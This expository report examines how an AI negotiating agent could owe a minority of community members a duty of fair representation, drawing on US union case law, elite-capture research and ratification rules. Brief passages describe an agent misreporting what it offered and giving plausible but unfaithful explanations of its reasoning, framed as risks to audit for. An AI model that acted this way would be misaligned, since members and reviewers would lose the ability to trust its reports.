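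Baron and Leshner add that people with conflicting absolute values can make any decision impossible. One member may forbid the loss of any forest while another forbids leaving any animal to suffer when the community could prevent it. If a trade would sacrifice forest to prevent suffering, both accepting and refusing it would violate someone's limit. Members would also have a reason to describe ordinary preferences as sacred, which is a common negotiating ploy.

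The averages in the example depend on losses falling on different people each time. If the same forty lose in every deal, they have no later gains to offset their losses, and their claim to protection is much stronger. Before any offer arrives, a community could give each sizeable group a limited number of vetoes, or let it exclude a limited amount of land from trade. The forty would then have to save their protection for what matters most to them, and the sixty would know in advance what they could still trade. Labour law protects minorities in other ways when a union bargains for everyone in a workplace, and a higher voting threshold could protect them without giving anyone a personal veto.

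## What does labour law require of an agent that members cannot opt out of?

In the United States, a union that wins majority support in a workplace bargains for everyone whose job falls within the group it represents. A worker who voted against the union, or never joined it, still works under its contract. She may not negotiate separate terms, and her employer may not bargain over her terms with anyone but the union. Under this arrangement, called exclusive representation, the union is an exclusive agent, a representative whose deals bind everyone in a group, including those who did not choose it. A community agent that could trade away the forest over the objections of the forty would have similar power.

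Since 1944, American courts have held that an exclusive agent, in return for its power to bind people, owes them a duty of fair representation.

### How the duty began

Bester William Steele was a Black fireman on the Louisville & Nashville Railroad. The Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen did not admit Black members, but most of the railroad's firemen were white and belonged to it, so it was the exclusive representative of all the firemen. In March 1940 the Brotherhood told 21 railroads that it wanted them to hire only "promotable" firemen. The railroads promoted only white firemen to engineer, so "promotable" excluded every Black fireman without mentioning race. A contract signed in February 1941 limited Black firemen to half of the jobs in each class of service and gave white men every vacancy until the share held by Black firemen fell to half. Nobody told the Black firemen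 about the contract until it was in force.

That spring the railroad declared the jobs in Steele's group vacant and gave them to four white men with less seniority. By his account, he lost 16 days of work and then got harder, worse-paid jobs. He could not join the union, bargain for himself, or count on the official board for railway disputes, which had refused to hear complaints from individual workers in more than 400 cases.

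Alabama's courts ruled that Steele had no claim, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Steele v. Louisville & Nashville Railroad* (1944). The Court reasoned that the Brotherhood's authority over Steele came entirely from an Act of Congress, since he had never consented to it. That authority resembled a legislature's, because the union could create and restrict the rights of the people it represented. A legislature must protect the people it governs equally, and a law that gave a union similar power without that duty might be unconstitutional. The Court therefore read the Act as requiring the union to represent everyone "without hostile discrimination, fairly, impartially, and in good faith".

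The Brotherhood could still choose its own members, but it had to consider non-members' views and, where fairness required it, give them notice and a hearing before it acted. Courts could award damages, forbid the discrimination and stop the railroad from benefiting from the contract. On this reasoning, a community agent would owe the duty to everyone whose claims it could sign away, including those with no vote on its mandate.

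### What the agent may still do

A union can treat the people it represents differently without breaching its duty of fair representation. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Huffman* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a contract that gave veterans seniority for their war service, even if they had never worked for Ford before it. Huffman had joined Ford in 1943, served in the war and returned in 1946 with 33 months of seniority. A veteran who had worked at Ford for only 16 months could have 36 months of seniority. Because Ford laid off junior workers first, Huffman and about 275 others sometimes lost work under this rule.

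The Court upheld the contract. It said a union must make an honest effort to serve everyone it represents, but nobody should expect a deal to satisfy them all. Negotiators could consider age, family responsibilities, injuries, public service and many other factors. They should be allowed "a wide range of reasonableness", as long as they acted honestly and in good faith.

By this standard, a community agent could probably accept the offer of 4, since it could decide without any hostility to the forty that the gain to the sixty was worth the loss to them.

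The duty also covers the handling of individual complaints. In *Vaca v. Sipes* (1967), a U.S. Supreme Court case, an employer had dismissed a man from a strenuous job because of poor health. His union pursued his complaint through several stages and sent him to a doctor, but dropped the case when the doctor's report went against him. The Court ruled that a worker has no absolute right to have the union take a complaint to arbitration. A union breaches its duty only if its conduct is arbitrary, discriminatory or in bad faith, and the man's side had not proved that this union's was. The Court added that if a worker won, the employer and the union should each pay for the harm its own fault had caused.

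A minority that distrusts its union cannot bargain for itself. In 1968, Black employees of the Emporium, a San Francisco department store, accused it of racial discrimination. Their union took up the complaint, but some employees thought its procedure was inadequate and wanted to deal with the store's president directly. They picketed the store and called for a boycott, and the store fired two of them. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 against them, as Ballotpedia's *Emporium Capwell Co. v. Western Addition Community Organization* records. The majority thought that separate bargaining would divide the workers and weaken the union. It also pointed out that minorities had other protections, including the union's duty of fair representation.

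A value community that copied this rule would forbid the forty from sending their own agent to the talks. The forty would then depend heavily on the duty, so it matters how much the duty protects them in practice.

### A deal worse than surrender

*Air Line Pilots Association v. O'Neill* (1991) concerned how bad a deal a union can make before it breaches its duty. Continental Airlines entered bankruptcy in September 1983, cancelled its contract with its pilots and cut their pay and benefits by more than half. Their union called a strike that lasted more than two years. Nearly all of the roughly 2,000 pilots supported it at first, but Continental hired about 1,000 replacements and took back about 400 strikers. By August 1985 it had 1,600 working pilots, and 1,000 remained on strike.

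The next month Continental invited bids for a large number of future posts, including 441 for captains and first officers. It had always awarded posts by seniority. When several hundred strikers applied, it questioned whether they really meant to come back and announced that working pilots had won all the posts. The union then negotiated a settlement that gave each striker three options:

- **Return to work.** A pilot who dropped all claims against Continental could have a share of the new posts. Working pilots got the first 100 captain's jobs and returning strikers the next 70, after which the two groups were eligible in equal numbers.
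- **Leave with severance pay.** Most pilots who chose this received $4,000 for each year of service. The 366 who took the money got an average of more than $47,000.
- **Keep the right to sue.** These pilots could return only after everyone who had chosen to drop their claims and go back.

A group of former strikers sued the union. They argued that the deal was worse than surrender, because if the union had called off the strike, seniority would have put them ahead of the working pilots for every new post. They also complained that the union had avoided a vote on the deal. The trial judge thought the settlement looked "atrocious in retrospect" but dismissed the case. An appeals court disagreed, saying a jury could find it arbitrary to accept less than surrender would have brought.

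The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the union but rejected its argument that good faith and equal treatment were enough. The Court compared the union's duty to that of a trustee, a lawyer or a company director, who must be competent as well as honest. But it set a low standard for competence, under which a deal is arbitrary only if, given the facts and the law at the time, it is so far outside a "wide range of reasonableness" that it is irrational.

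Even assuming that the settlement was worse than surrender, the justices found it rational. Continental insisted that the posts were already filled. A court had rejected a similar claim by another airline, but that ruling was under appeal, and it was unclear whether strikers with more seniority could displace the pilots who had replaced them. Surrender might therefore have led to years of litigation, while the settlement gave the strikers some jobs at once. Almost a third of them preferred the settlement's severance pay, which they would not have received by surrendering.

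It was enough for the Court that a rational union could have weighed all these points. The Court did not find that the negotiators had actually done so, and it did not decide whether the union had acted in bad faith.

### How often do members win?

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) investigates charges against unions and employers in most of the private sector, but not in airlines or railways. The Center for American Progress calculated in *The NLRB Is Throwing Out Charges Alleging Employers Engaged in Unfair Labor Practices* that the board dismissed 82 percent of workers' charges against unions between January 2025 and April 2026, about the same share as in 2024. The figure excludes charges that people withdrew without getting anything.

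Older official data broadly agree with it. The NLRB's *Analysis of Methods of Disposition of Unfair Labor Practice Cases Closed* covers 5,982 charges against unions in the 2010 fiscal year, some of which employers may have filed. The board dismissed about 76 percent of those not withdrawn. Appeals seldom help. According to Abruzzo's *Report on the Midwinter Meeting* (2024), the board's legal office processed 312 appeals in cases against unions in the 2023 fiscal year, reversing none and sending two back for further work.

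| Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|
| US workers' charges against unions, January 2025 to April 2026, without withdrawals (Center for American Progress) | 82% dismissed |
| All US charges against unions, fiscal 2010 (NLRB) | 50% dismissed, 34% withdrawn, 16% settled |
| US appeals in cases against unions, fiscal 2023 (Abruzzo) | None of 312 reversed, 2 sent back |
| Fair-representation complaints in British Columbia, decisions from 2000, 2002, 2004 and 2006 | 130 of 138 dismissed, 8 upheld |

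The American figures include every kind of charge against unions, so they are only a rough guide to how often fair-representation claims succeed. The Canadian figures are more specific. British Columbia's law uses the same three terms as *Vaca*, and its labour board upheld only about 6 percent of complaints. Between 2001 and 2005, the annual share never exceeded 9 percent.

### Good unions or a weak standard?

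These numbers could mean that unions mostly treat their members fairly. In 2002, the legal scholar Michael Lynk attributed Canada's low success rate partly to the generally satisfactory quality of unions' work. Some complaints may also be tactical. In a 1987 study of a woodworkers' union in British Columbia, Knight found that branches with many complaints also had more of them rejected, which suggested that some members complained mainly to annoy their leaders. Knight's separate survey of 88 union staff suggests that the duty can improve behaviour even when nobody wins a case. Most of those who handled grievances knew that a member might complain, and took precautions such as recording their decisions in writing.

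The low success rate could also mean that the standard is too weak. Lynk gave the modest legal standard as the other reason for it. Goldberg argued in 2000 that officials who deliberately mishandle a critic's complaint can easily pass it off as carelessness. In the United States, carelessness alone is not a breach. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, wrote that unions had been able to use this defence to defeat claims "with ease". Robb (2018), the labour board's general counsel, tried to restrict the defence in *General Counsel's Instructions Regarding Section 8(b)(1)(A) Duty of Fair Representation Charges*. Robb wanted unions that had lost track of a complaint to show that they had reasonable systems for tracking complaints. The board's legal office later withdrew the instructions.

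Workers who complain are also at a practical disadvantage. In the British Columbia cases, nearly three quarters had no representative, while the union had one in 80 percent of cases. In more than 40 percent of the complaints, the worker did not specify whether the union's conduct was arbitrary, discriminatory or in bad faith. About a third concerned a dismissal or layoff, and someone who has just lost a job may struggle to pay even the $100 filing fee. But a representative may not make much difference, since four of the eight successful complainants had none. In the American figures, individual workers also do badly against employers, with the board dismissing 67 percent of their charges in 2025 and early 2026, compared with 35 percent of those that unions filed.

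Success rates cannot show which explanation is right, because most claims would fail under either one. *O'Neill* is more informative because the Supreme Court assumed that the union had made a bad deal and still found no breach. A failed claim is therefore poor evidence that a union represented its members well. To settle the matter, independent reviewers would have to judge a random sample of unions' decisions, including those nobody complained about.

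### Would an AI agent meet the standard?

Suppose the agent may trade 60 of the community's 100 units at the offered rate, and the counterparty will take either damaged pasture or old forest. Each of the forty loses 160 if the agent gives up all the pasture first, but 360 if it gives up only forest. The sixty gain 120 either way. If the agent chose to give up only forest because the forty had criticised the community's leaders, it would breach the duty by discriminating against them. Giving up only forest might be lawful if the counterparty wanted nothing else.

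Discrimination can be hard to spot, as the word "promotable" shows. An agent that misread members' religious language could likewise disadvantage a whole group without identifying that group. But software is easier to test than a union official. A community could run copies of its agent through the same simulated talks many times, changing only how the forty express themselves or whether they have criticised the leaders, and compare the results.

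**Arbitrary conduct.** Giving up 60 units of forest for no reason would seem irrational, since each of the forty would lose 200 more and nobody would benefit. Under *O'Neill*, though, the agent would probably pass the test for arbitrariness if its defenders suggested a reason afterwards, such as a risk that the counterparty would lose interest in the pasture.

If a software fault deleted the forty's messages, a court that followed the rule for unions might excuse it as carelessness. That would be too lenient, because a software fault can affect thousands of members and recur in every negotiation, while a union official who forgets a complaint usually harms one worker. Robb's proposal would suit an AI agent better than it suited unions, because testing software before each negotiation is relatively cheap. Under it, whoever ran the agent could plead honest mistake only if they had tested the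 agent for that kind of fault.

**Bad faith** in a union means things like revenge, dishonesty or favouritism. It is unclear whether software can have such motives, but a community could look for bad faith without settling that question. It could check whether the people behind the agent are acting in bad faith, for instance a leader who secretly instructs it to ignore the forty; whether the agent's objective serves the developer instead of the members; and whether the agent is honest with members. If the agent tells the forty that it asked for 8 and the transcript shows that it never did, it has misled them, whether or not it had a motive.

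### Should recorded reasoning mean stricter review?

A community could require its agent to record its reasoning before every offer. Reviewers could then check whether the agent had considered the pasture at all, rather than imagining what a rational negotiator might have thought, as the Supreme Court did in *O'Neill*.

This would weaken one argument for leniency but not another. The Supreme Court deferred to the union mainly because it thought Congress wanted unions and employers, rather than judges, to decide the terms of their contracts. Better records would not make a judge better at deciding how much forest a community should give up. Reviewers could therefore be stricter about how the agent reached a deal while remaining lenient about its terms. The appeals court in *O'Neill* had used a test of this kind, which required "fair and impartial consideration of the interests of all employees",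 but the Supreme Court thought it would lead judges to second-guess the contracts. Judges would have less need to do that if they had a record of what the agent considered.

But the record might be inaccurate. A language model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with what produced its decision, and training it to satisfy reviewers could make such explanations more common. Union staff create a similar problem when they document their decisions to protect themselves. Reviewers could check a stated reason by removing the circumstance it cites and running the agent again. If the agent says it gave up forest because the counterparty did not want pasture, it should choose differently when the counterparty wants both.

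The records also show the least the community would accept, which would help the counterparty bargain. A reviewer bound to confidentiality could read them during the talks, and members could see them afterwards unless the community expected to bargain with the same counterparty again.

### Where the comparison with unions fails

The duty of fair representation exists because a statute gives unions power over people who never agreed to it. No statute gives a community agent such power, and a conservationist who dislikes its deals can leave the movement, but leaving would not save the forest. In *Steele*, the Supreme Court was concerned that the minority had no other way to protect its interests. The forty would be in the same position if the counterparty dealt only with the community's agent. A community could write the duty into its own rules without waiting for a legislature.

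An AI agent also has a weaker claim to deference than a union does. Union members can vote out their officers or choose another union. In *O'Neill* the union argued that this made any duty of competence unnecessary, and the Court replied that courts review even the decisions of elected legislatures. If a union needs review even though its members elect its officers, an agent whose developer nobody elected should face at least as much review.

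The current duty may also not cover a value community's most important disputes. According to the NLRB's *Right to fair representation*, it applies to a union's dealings with the employer but not ordinarily to internal union affairs. The forty could lose before the talks begin, when members draft the mandate. An agent that faithfully followed an unfair mandate might not breach the duty, so a community would have to apply the duty to the drafting as well.

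Remedies are harder too. A court can order a union to pay a dismissed worker, but an AI agent has no money of its own, and no payment restores an old forest. *Vaca* suggests dividing the damages by fault, so the developer would pay for faults in the software, the leaders for improper instructions, and the counterparty for any part it played. Only a review before the land changes hands would protect the forest. That would delay every deal, and a counterparty would probably want a fixed deadline for objections before committing.

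## How do leaders and insiders take control of a collective representative?

Union officers owe a duty to everyone the union bargains for, but they also influence what members hear, when members vote and who sits at the bargaining table. The people who run a community agent could have similar influence. Elite capture occurs when leaders or insiders use a collective body for their own aims. It does not require fraud, and leaders who do it may believe they are serving the members.

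### The iron law of oligarchy

The sociologist Robert Michels thought that every large organisation ends up under the control of a few people. According to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024), he was an active member of Germany's Social Democrats from 1902 to 1907 and used the party, the first socialist party with a million members, as his case study. Michels, in *Oligarchy*, an extract from his book *Political Parties*, reasoned roughly as follows:

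1. People without wealth or power can win only by acting together, so they need an organisation.
2. Thousands of members cannot meet to decide everything, so they appoint delegates.
3. The delegates' work becomes complicated and demands expertise that most members have no time to acquire.
4. Delegates with that expertise are hard to replace, which gives them power over the people who appointed them.
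5. Most members are glad to leave the work to someone else, so few of them supervise the delegates.
6. Delegates come to regard their office as their own property and use its powers to keep it.

He summed up the conclusion as "Who says organization, says oligarchy."

Early labour groups tried to prevent leaders from taking control. Some English unions chose delegates by lot or in rotation. Leagues of Italian farm workers required a four-fifths majority to elect a chief, and their representative could not open wage talks without written authorization signed by every member. Michels thought such rules could work only on a very small scale.

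He also described how leaders kept control. They worded questions ambiguously, timed motions to suit themselves and sent important matters to committees that met in private. In parts of Germany, they took turns nominating one another as delegates to party congresses. Leaders could even gain power by offering to resign. In 1906, 24 of the 27 socialists in Italy's Chamber of Deputies resigned their seats after disagreeing with their party's members about a general strike, and voters re-elected all but three of them.

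Calling this a law overstates the case. Large groups clearly need delegates, but as McMahon (1967) pointed out in *Union Democracy*, it does not follow that appointing them makes everyone else apathetic, so researchers have to test that claim.

An AI agent would weaken part of the argument because it could consult ten thousand members in a day and explain a contract to any of them, making expertise less scarce. But members might be just as glad to leave the work to others. And if only one firm knew how to configure the agent, that firm could become as hard to replace as a party veteran.

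### The printers who kept two parties

The best-known counterexample to the iron law is the International Typographical Union, a North American printers' union that Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied in their 1956 book *Union Democracy*. The union had a working two-party system, which showed Lipset that the law "was not made of iron" (Lipset 1988). He recalled that they surveyed ordinary members, the chairmen of printing shops and the leaders of both parties in the union's New York branch.

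Brewster's *Parties in the Printing Trades* (1922) described the parties as already an accepted, even "respectable", part of the union's life. The opposition at the time wanted more space in the official journal for dissenting opinions.

Several conditions helped to keep the union competitive:

- **Friendship.** Printers often spent their free time together, so opponents of the leadership could reach other members without using official channels.
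- **Independent branches.** Local unions that valued their autonomy had founded the national union. The large ones could afford to support the national opposition, while small ones depended too much on the leadership.
- **Similar members.** Strauss (1991), in *Union Democracy*, reports that disputes in unions like this one were mostly about dealings with outsiders and rarely threatened members' sense of belonging together.
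- **Good pay.** Strauss also cites Lipset's point that officers in well-paid occupations, such as airline pilots, lose little by returning to their old jobs. In an unskilled trade, an officer may fight much harder to avoid going back.

Strauss attributes the later decline of the printers' democracy partly to mergers of small branches and to a split between typographers and lower-status mailers. The union had also done poorly at including women and minorities in its affairs. Kerrissey likewise found that union constitutions from 1900 to 2005 contained fewer democratic provisions after a merger than before. Value communities that merge to gain bargaining power could therefore lose some control over their leaders.

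It is hard to tell which conditions mattered most. AcaWiki's *Union democracy* notes that the 1956 book mostly compared factors two at a time, so it could not estimate how much each contributed. Using the book's strict definition of a party, Strauss found only one other union body with a true party system, a 13,000-member branch of Australian ironworkers.

McMahon's study suggests that a community might not need full-scale parties. She compared the printers' branch in Portland, Oregon, with three other unions in the printing trades. The two parties had no formal organisation there, but members could force any issue to a vote, and even inactive members knew how. The president could not break a tie, and officers could not make exceptions to the rules. Of the four, this branch had the highest turnover of officers. In the other three, officers tended to seek out the next candidates themselves.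 But McMahon interviewed only 56 people, and union officers had chosen them.

### How much did capture cost in Indonesia?

Case studies can show that leaders take advantage of their position, but they seldom measure how much members lose. In *Does Elite Capture Matter?*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) measured this for welfare programmes in 400 Indonesian villages. They asked residents to name their neighbourhood's leaders and the leaders' relatives, then compared leaders' families with other households with the same level of consumption. They distinguished formal leaders, who held government office, from informal ones, such as teachers and religious leaders.

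The researchers also ran an experiment when the government expanded a cash programme for very poor families. In half of the villages, officials chose recipients in the usual way, by estimating each household's poverty from its possessions. In the other half, residents ranked households at a meeting. Attendance was 15 percent of households when the meeting was for leaders only and 59 percent when it was open to everyone.

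The table shows how much more or less likely leaders' families were to receive benefits, in percentage points. The last two columns show how much two reforms would increase welfare, as a share of the most each programme could achieve by reaching exactly the poorest households.

| Programme | Formal leaders' families | Informal leaders' families | Gain from ending formal leaders' advantage | Gain from measuring poverty better |
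|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier cash payments | +4.7 | −6.6 | 0.8 | 17.0 |
| Health insurance | +8.2 | −6.4 | 1.2 | 16.6 |
| Subsidised rice | +3.2 | −6.1 | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| New cash programme (experiment) | −3.4 to −4.2 | −2.0 to −3.3 | −0.2 | 15.0 |

Formal leaders' families had an advantage in the three existing programmes, while informal leaders' families received less than similar households. In the experiment, neither kind of leader gained, and leaders-only meetings did not favour leaders' families significantly more than open meetings did. This is possibly because only about 12 percent of households received the new payments, and a village head can pass as middle-income more easily than as very poor.

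Capture also did little harm where it occurred. Formal leaders and their relatives were only 9 percent richer than other households, so a payment misdirected to them did nearly as much good as it would have elsewhere. Better measurement would have helped more than 20 times as much as ending capture.

This suggests that a community agent that misunderstands its members could do more damage than dishonest leaders. But the comparison is limited, because a village head could influence who received a payment but not its size, which the government decided. A leader who influences a negotiation can make the whole deal worse. Suppose a counterparty would prevent 4 units of suffering for each unit of nature, but offers a leader a well-paid post if the community accepts 3. On a trade of 100 units of nature, the leader would gain a salary and the community would lose 100 units of prevented suffering,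 which every member cares about.

In an earlier version of the paper, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2013) found that formal leaders' families gained their advantage when officials handed out benefits, not when they drew up the lists of recipients. A community that watches only how its mandate is drafted could miss what happens when its agent carries out a deal.

### Who gets into the room

Leaders can distort a group's voice without taking anything. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò describes a freelance journalist who offered him a story because she did not know what it was like to be Black. She had in mind people from a poor, segregated neighbourhood. Táíwò is Black, but he is a professor and did not grow up in such a place. He says that if he had, he and the journalist would probably never have been on the phone.

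He argues that newsrooms, conference rooms and bargaining tables select for people who already have some advantage, such as education or money. The members of a marginalised group who get in are therefore likely to differ from those who do not. American immigration law favoured skilled workers like his parents, which helps explain why Nigerian-Americans are unusually well educated. When others in the room defer to whoever shares a group's identity, they may give the group's most advantaged members control of its agenda.

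Táíwò accepts that deferring to someone from a group is often better than ignoring the group, and that the person present may well know more than anyone else in the room. Someone who is unusual within a group can still represent it well, but a shared identity is weak evidence of shared interests. A counterparty that consults a few prominent conservationists could sincerely but mistakenly believe it has heard from the movement.

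Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò would rather build new institutions than decide who should speak in the existing ones. In Flint, Michigan, for example, officials said the water was safe when it was contaminated with lead. Residents worked with scientists, gave their neighbours sampling kits and showed that the official report was wrong. An AI agent could make this kind of cooperation easier by interviewing people who would never attend a meeting. But if it gave more weight to fluent answers, it could still favour the people who already get heard.

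### Where insiders could steer a community agent

Using an AI agent removes some of the opportunities to take control that exist with a human negotiator. The agent has no career to protect, so a counterparty cannot win it over with a job offer. It can also interview everyone at little cost, so leaders lose a practical excuse for consulting only a few people.

However, leaders may still control **the list of people the agent interviews**. McMahon had to ask union officers to draw her samples because the Portland unions did not allow anyone to publish their membership rolls. One officer never did, and that union's president arranged eight interviews instead. Even inviting everyone can produce a skewed sample. If a quarter of the sixty people with a rate of 2 and half of the forty with a rate of 8 answered, the agent would hear from 15 and 20 people respectively. The median rate would be 8,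 so the agent would refuse the offer of 4 that a majority wants.

Leaders would also keep their power over **questions and background material**. The member whose rate rises as nature becomes scarcer would most like the community to trade 50 units at the offered rate of 4. She values that trade at a net gain of about 61 units of prevented suffering. If leaders allow a vote only on trading 75 units or none, she will support 75 because she still gains about 23. Even if no one lied, a community made up entirely of people like her would approve a trade 50% larger than the one they all want.

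**Timing** might become a more powerful tool for leaders. Strauss describes American union presidents who retire mid-term so that the board can appoint a successor, who then stands for election as the incumbent. Community leaders could similarly open talks while their opponents are away or just before new members gain a vote. A human negotiation usually takes long enough for members to notice, but two AI agents could finish one overnight.

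**Side benefits** can go to people other than the negotiator. A counterparty could offer a leader a post, or offer the agent's developer a large contract for other work. The developer would then have a reason to make the agent settle for less.

Power moves from negotiators to the developers and operators who choose the agent's **model and instructions**. A leader who wanted to bias a team of human interviewers would have to persuade many people, any of whom might object or tell the members. An operator, who runs the agent day to day, could affect every interview by adding one sentence to its instructions. The model can also slant interviews without anyone intending it. But members can read written instructions and compare versions, which they cannot do with what a leader tells an interviewer in private.

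Confidential reports also give insiders power. The agent may learn each member's lowest acceptable rate and the highest rate the counterparty would accept, and an operator with access to its records could see both. If the reports showed that the counterparty would go up to 6, an insider who wanted a quick deal could tell members that the limit was 4, and they would have no way to check. An insider could also sell the community's minimum to the counterparty.

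### The case for leaders

Excluding leaders also has drawbacks. Alatas and colleagues note that local leaders often have better information than a central government about who is poor. They conclude that training leaders may do more good than keeping them out, even if some pocket part of the money. A conservation movement's leaders may likewise know which promises the counterparty has broken and which forests will recover.

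Leaders may also take a longer view than members. An experienced leader might be right to hold out when members want to accept the first offer. Some writers Strauss reviews feared that popular control would prevent unions from making hard choices, or that factions would paralyse them. Derek Bok and John Dunlop thought union members had suffered more from unimaginative administration than from corruption.

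But Strauss also reports that officers often misjudge what their members want, especially in undemocratic unions. A leader who knows more about forests may still not know how much forest other people would give up to prevent suffering. A community could let leaders advise on facts and tactics under their own names, while its agent learns exchange rates directly from members. Leaders could also argue openly that members should change those rates.

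### Separate roles, random selection and rival factions

A community could divide control of the agent. One group would choose the model and write its instructions, another would prepare the background material, and a third would keep the membership list and receive confidential reports. Strauss describes factory unions where one set of officers handles complaints against the employer and another runs internal business, an arrangement that makes it harder for one person to dominate. Officers are more independent if members elect them separately and they have their own budgets and staff.

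The arrangement is slower, and it fails if the groups cooperate with one another, as the German leaders did when they took turns as delegates. An outside body can provide limited protection. The United Auto Workers' independent review board seems to have done much to protect fair procedure in local branches, but Strauss adds that it has arguably avoided decisions that might threaten the national leadership.

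Choosing overseers by lot makes such cooperation harder. Suppose the community of one hundred draws 12 members at random to oversee its mandate. If the leaders have ten allies, on average only about one of them will be on the panel. The sixty would usually have a majority, but the chance that the panel includes none of the forty is about 1 in 750. Michels wrote that unions stopped choosing delegates by lot because the work required special skills. A panel that only oversees the mandate needs fewer skills than a negotiator, and an AI system, preferably one that the agent's operators do not control, could explain technical points.

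Random selection works only if the people chosen agree to serve. When McMahon asked 15 bookbinders for interviews, four declined, and none of the four voted or attended meetings. A community could pay panel members and hold meetings at convenient times, but it would probably still miss some of the people it most needs to hear from.

Rival factions have a stronger motive to look for abuses, since they hope to replace the people in charge. Strauss thinks a reasonable test of union democracy is whether members can oppose their leaders without losing much. For a community agent, this would mean giving the opposition the same access as the leadership to the instructions, the members and the background material. Each faction could also test a copy of the agent that excludes members' confidential answers. A faction could use its copy to show members how different wording changes the agent's behaviour,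 whereas the printers' opposition had to ask for more space in a journal.

The forty could not expect to win power in this way if members always voted according to their exchange rates, because the sixty would outvote them every time. The printers' parties, by contrast, competed for members who had much in common. The forty would still have good reason to search for a missing option or a biased instruction that the sixty might never notice, but they would also have reason to exaggerate what they found. A randomly chosen panel could hear both factions and decide which complaints justify an audit.

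## When must members approve a deal, and how can they hold the agent to account?

A panel chosen by lot can look for abuses, but it cannot stop an honest deal that most members dislike. Members can keep that power by requiring ratification, which means that a negotiated deal becomes binding only once they consent to it, by a vote or in some other way. The voting rule also affects the talks, because the counterparty knows that any deal has to pass.

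### Two negotiations at once

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described talks between governments as a two-level game. Each negotiator bargains with the other side and with the people at home who must approve the result. Putnam called the set of deals that would win the necessary vote at home the *win-set*. The two sides can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap. Members vote yes or no on the finished text, since any amendment would also need the other side's consent. They therefore choose between that deal and no deal, even if they can imagine a better one.

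In the community of one hundred, a simple majority approves any offer to prevent at least 2 units of suffering for each unit of nature, so the offer of 4 passes by 60 votes to 40. The forty who vote against it all want 8. A two-thirds rule requires 67 votes, so at least seven of the forty must also agree. The offer of 4 then fails, and the counterparty has to offer 8. If it will go no higher than 6, there is no deal.

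A small win-set can also be an advantage. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1960 that a negotiator's power often comes from being visibly unable to make concessions. Putnam gives the example of the Panama Canal talks, in which the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

The table applies Schelling's idea to a trade of all 100 units. It assumes the two sides settle halfway between the lowest rate that would pass and the highest the counterparty would offer. The last two columns show gains and losses in units of prevented suffering.

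| Most the counterparty would offer | Voting rule | Rate agreed | Each of the sixty | Each of the forty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Simple majority | 4 | +200 | −400 |
| 6 | Two-thirds | No deal | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Simple majority | 6 | +400 | −200 |
| 10 | Two-thirds | 9 | +700 | +100 |

The two-thirds rule works like a veto for the forty. It helps everyone if the counterparty can pay enough and blocks the deal if it cannot. The sixty should prefer the rule if they think there is more than a 40 percent chance that the higher limit is the true one.

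The rule makes so much difference because this community has only two kinds of member. If ten members had a rate of 1, ten a rate of 2, and so on up to 10, the lowest offer to pass would be 6 under a simple majority and 7 under a two-thirds rule. Turnout also matters. If all of the forty voted but only 35 of the sixty did, the offer of 4 would fail even under a simple majority.

### Does it pay to be hard to please?

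A smaller win-set rules out good deals as well as bad ones. Humphreys notes in *Strategic Ratification* that when each vote is final, the need for ratification can help or hurt either negotiator. He also modelled voters who can reject one offer in the hope of a better one, including in bargaining over public goods. If everyone prefers every possible deal to the status quo, Schelling's idea holds except when the negotiators are very impatient and there is little room for compromise.

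This is encouraging for a community whose members all want a deal and disagree only about which one. But it does not cover the forty, who would rather have no deal than accept 4.

*Group bargaining* (Sethi and Yoo, 2024) models two groups dividing a fixed gain, each with its own threshold for ratification. A group with a higher threshold gets a larger share and divides it more equally among its members. University of Utah's *Rules for effective intergroup bargaining* explains why, using the example of a treaty between the United States and Canada. If a simple majority of senators could ratify the treaty, Canada could offer terms that were good for only 26 of the 50 states. Under a two-thirds rule, Canada has to satisfy 34, so it is less able to play the states off against one another.

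Sethi and Yoo also found that a group gets less when only some of its members can influence proposals. The others know they cannot shape a deal to suit themselves, so they accept less. The gains are also shared less equally, especially when few members have influence.

In a 1944 treaty, the United States gave Mexico more water from the Colorado River, which mainly California farmers used, and got more water from the Rio Grande, which only Texas could use. The Senate had delegated important parts of the negotiation to a committee with a Texan chairman. But the treaty needed the votes of 64 of the 96 senators, which limited how far Mexico could favour Texas at California's expense.

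People in this model care only about their own share, while the forty care about the whole forest. A counterparty could still divide a value community, for example by sparing the wetlands that 51 members love most and clearing the woods that the other 49 love. A higher approval threshold would make that harder. The result on delegation is also a reason not to let a small committee write the agent's instructions, even if its members are honest.

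### When union members refuse a recommended deal

In September 2024, leaders of a union representing 33,000 Boeing workers recommended a contract that would raise pay by 25 percent over four years. The union's president told members he could not guarantee that a strike would win more. Even so, 94.6 percent of voters rejected the contract (Koenig and Valdes, 2024, *Boeing machinists vote to strike after 95% reject contract*).

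In October 2024, Boeing offered its machinists a 35 percent raise. The union's negotiators made no recommendation, and 64 percent voted against the offer, according to North Platte Post's *Boeing workers reject new labor contract, extending strike* (2024). *Boeing machinists strike finally ends as workers vote to accept contract* (Koenig, Wasson and Schoenbaum, 2024) reports that 59 percent voted to accept a 38 percent raise after a 53-day strike.

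Boeing estimated that average pay would reach $119,309 by the end of the final contract, compared with $106,350 under the first offer. The difference is nearly $13,000 a year, while the average worker lost about $11,000 over 53 days without pay. But the workers did not win back their pension plan, and Boeing announced about 17,000 job cuts during the strike.

Workers at Boeing's plants near St. Louis gained much less by rejecting offers. Fortune (2025) reported that about 3,200 of them were preparing to strike after rejecting an agreement that their leaders had called "landmark" and that would have raised pay by 20 percent over four years. They turned down three more offers and struck for 102 days before accepting a fifth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Boeing Union Accepts Contract Offer, Ending 102-Day Strike* (2025). News From The States reported that the contract raised pay by 8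 percent in the first year and 4 percent in each of the next four, which again adds up to 20 percent after four years.

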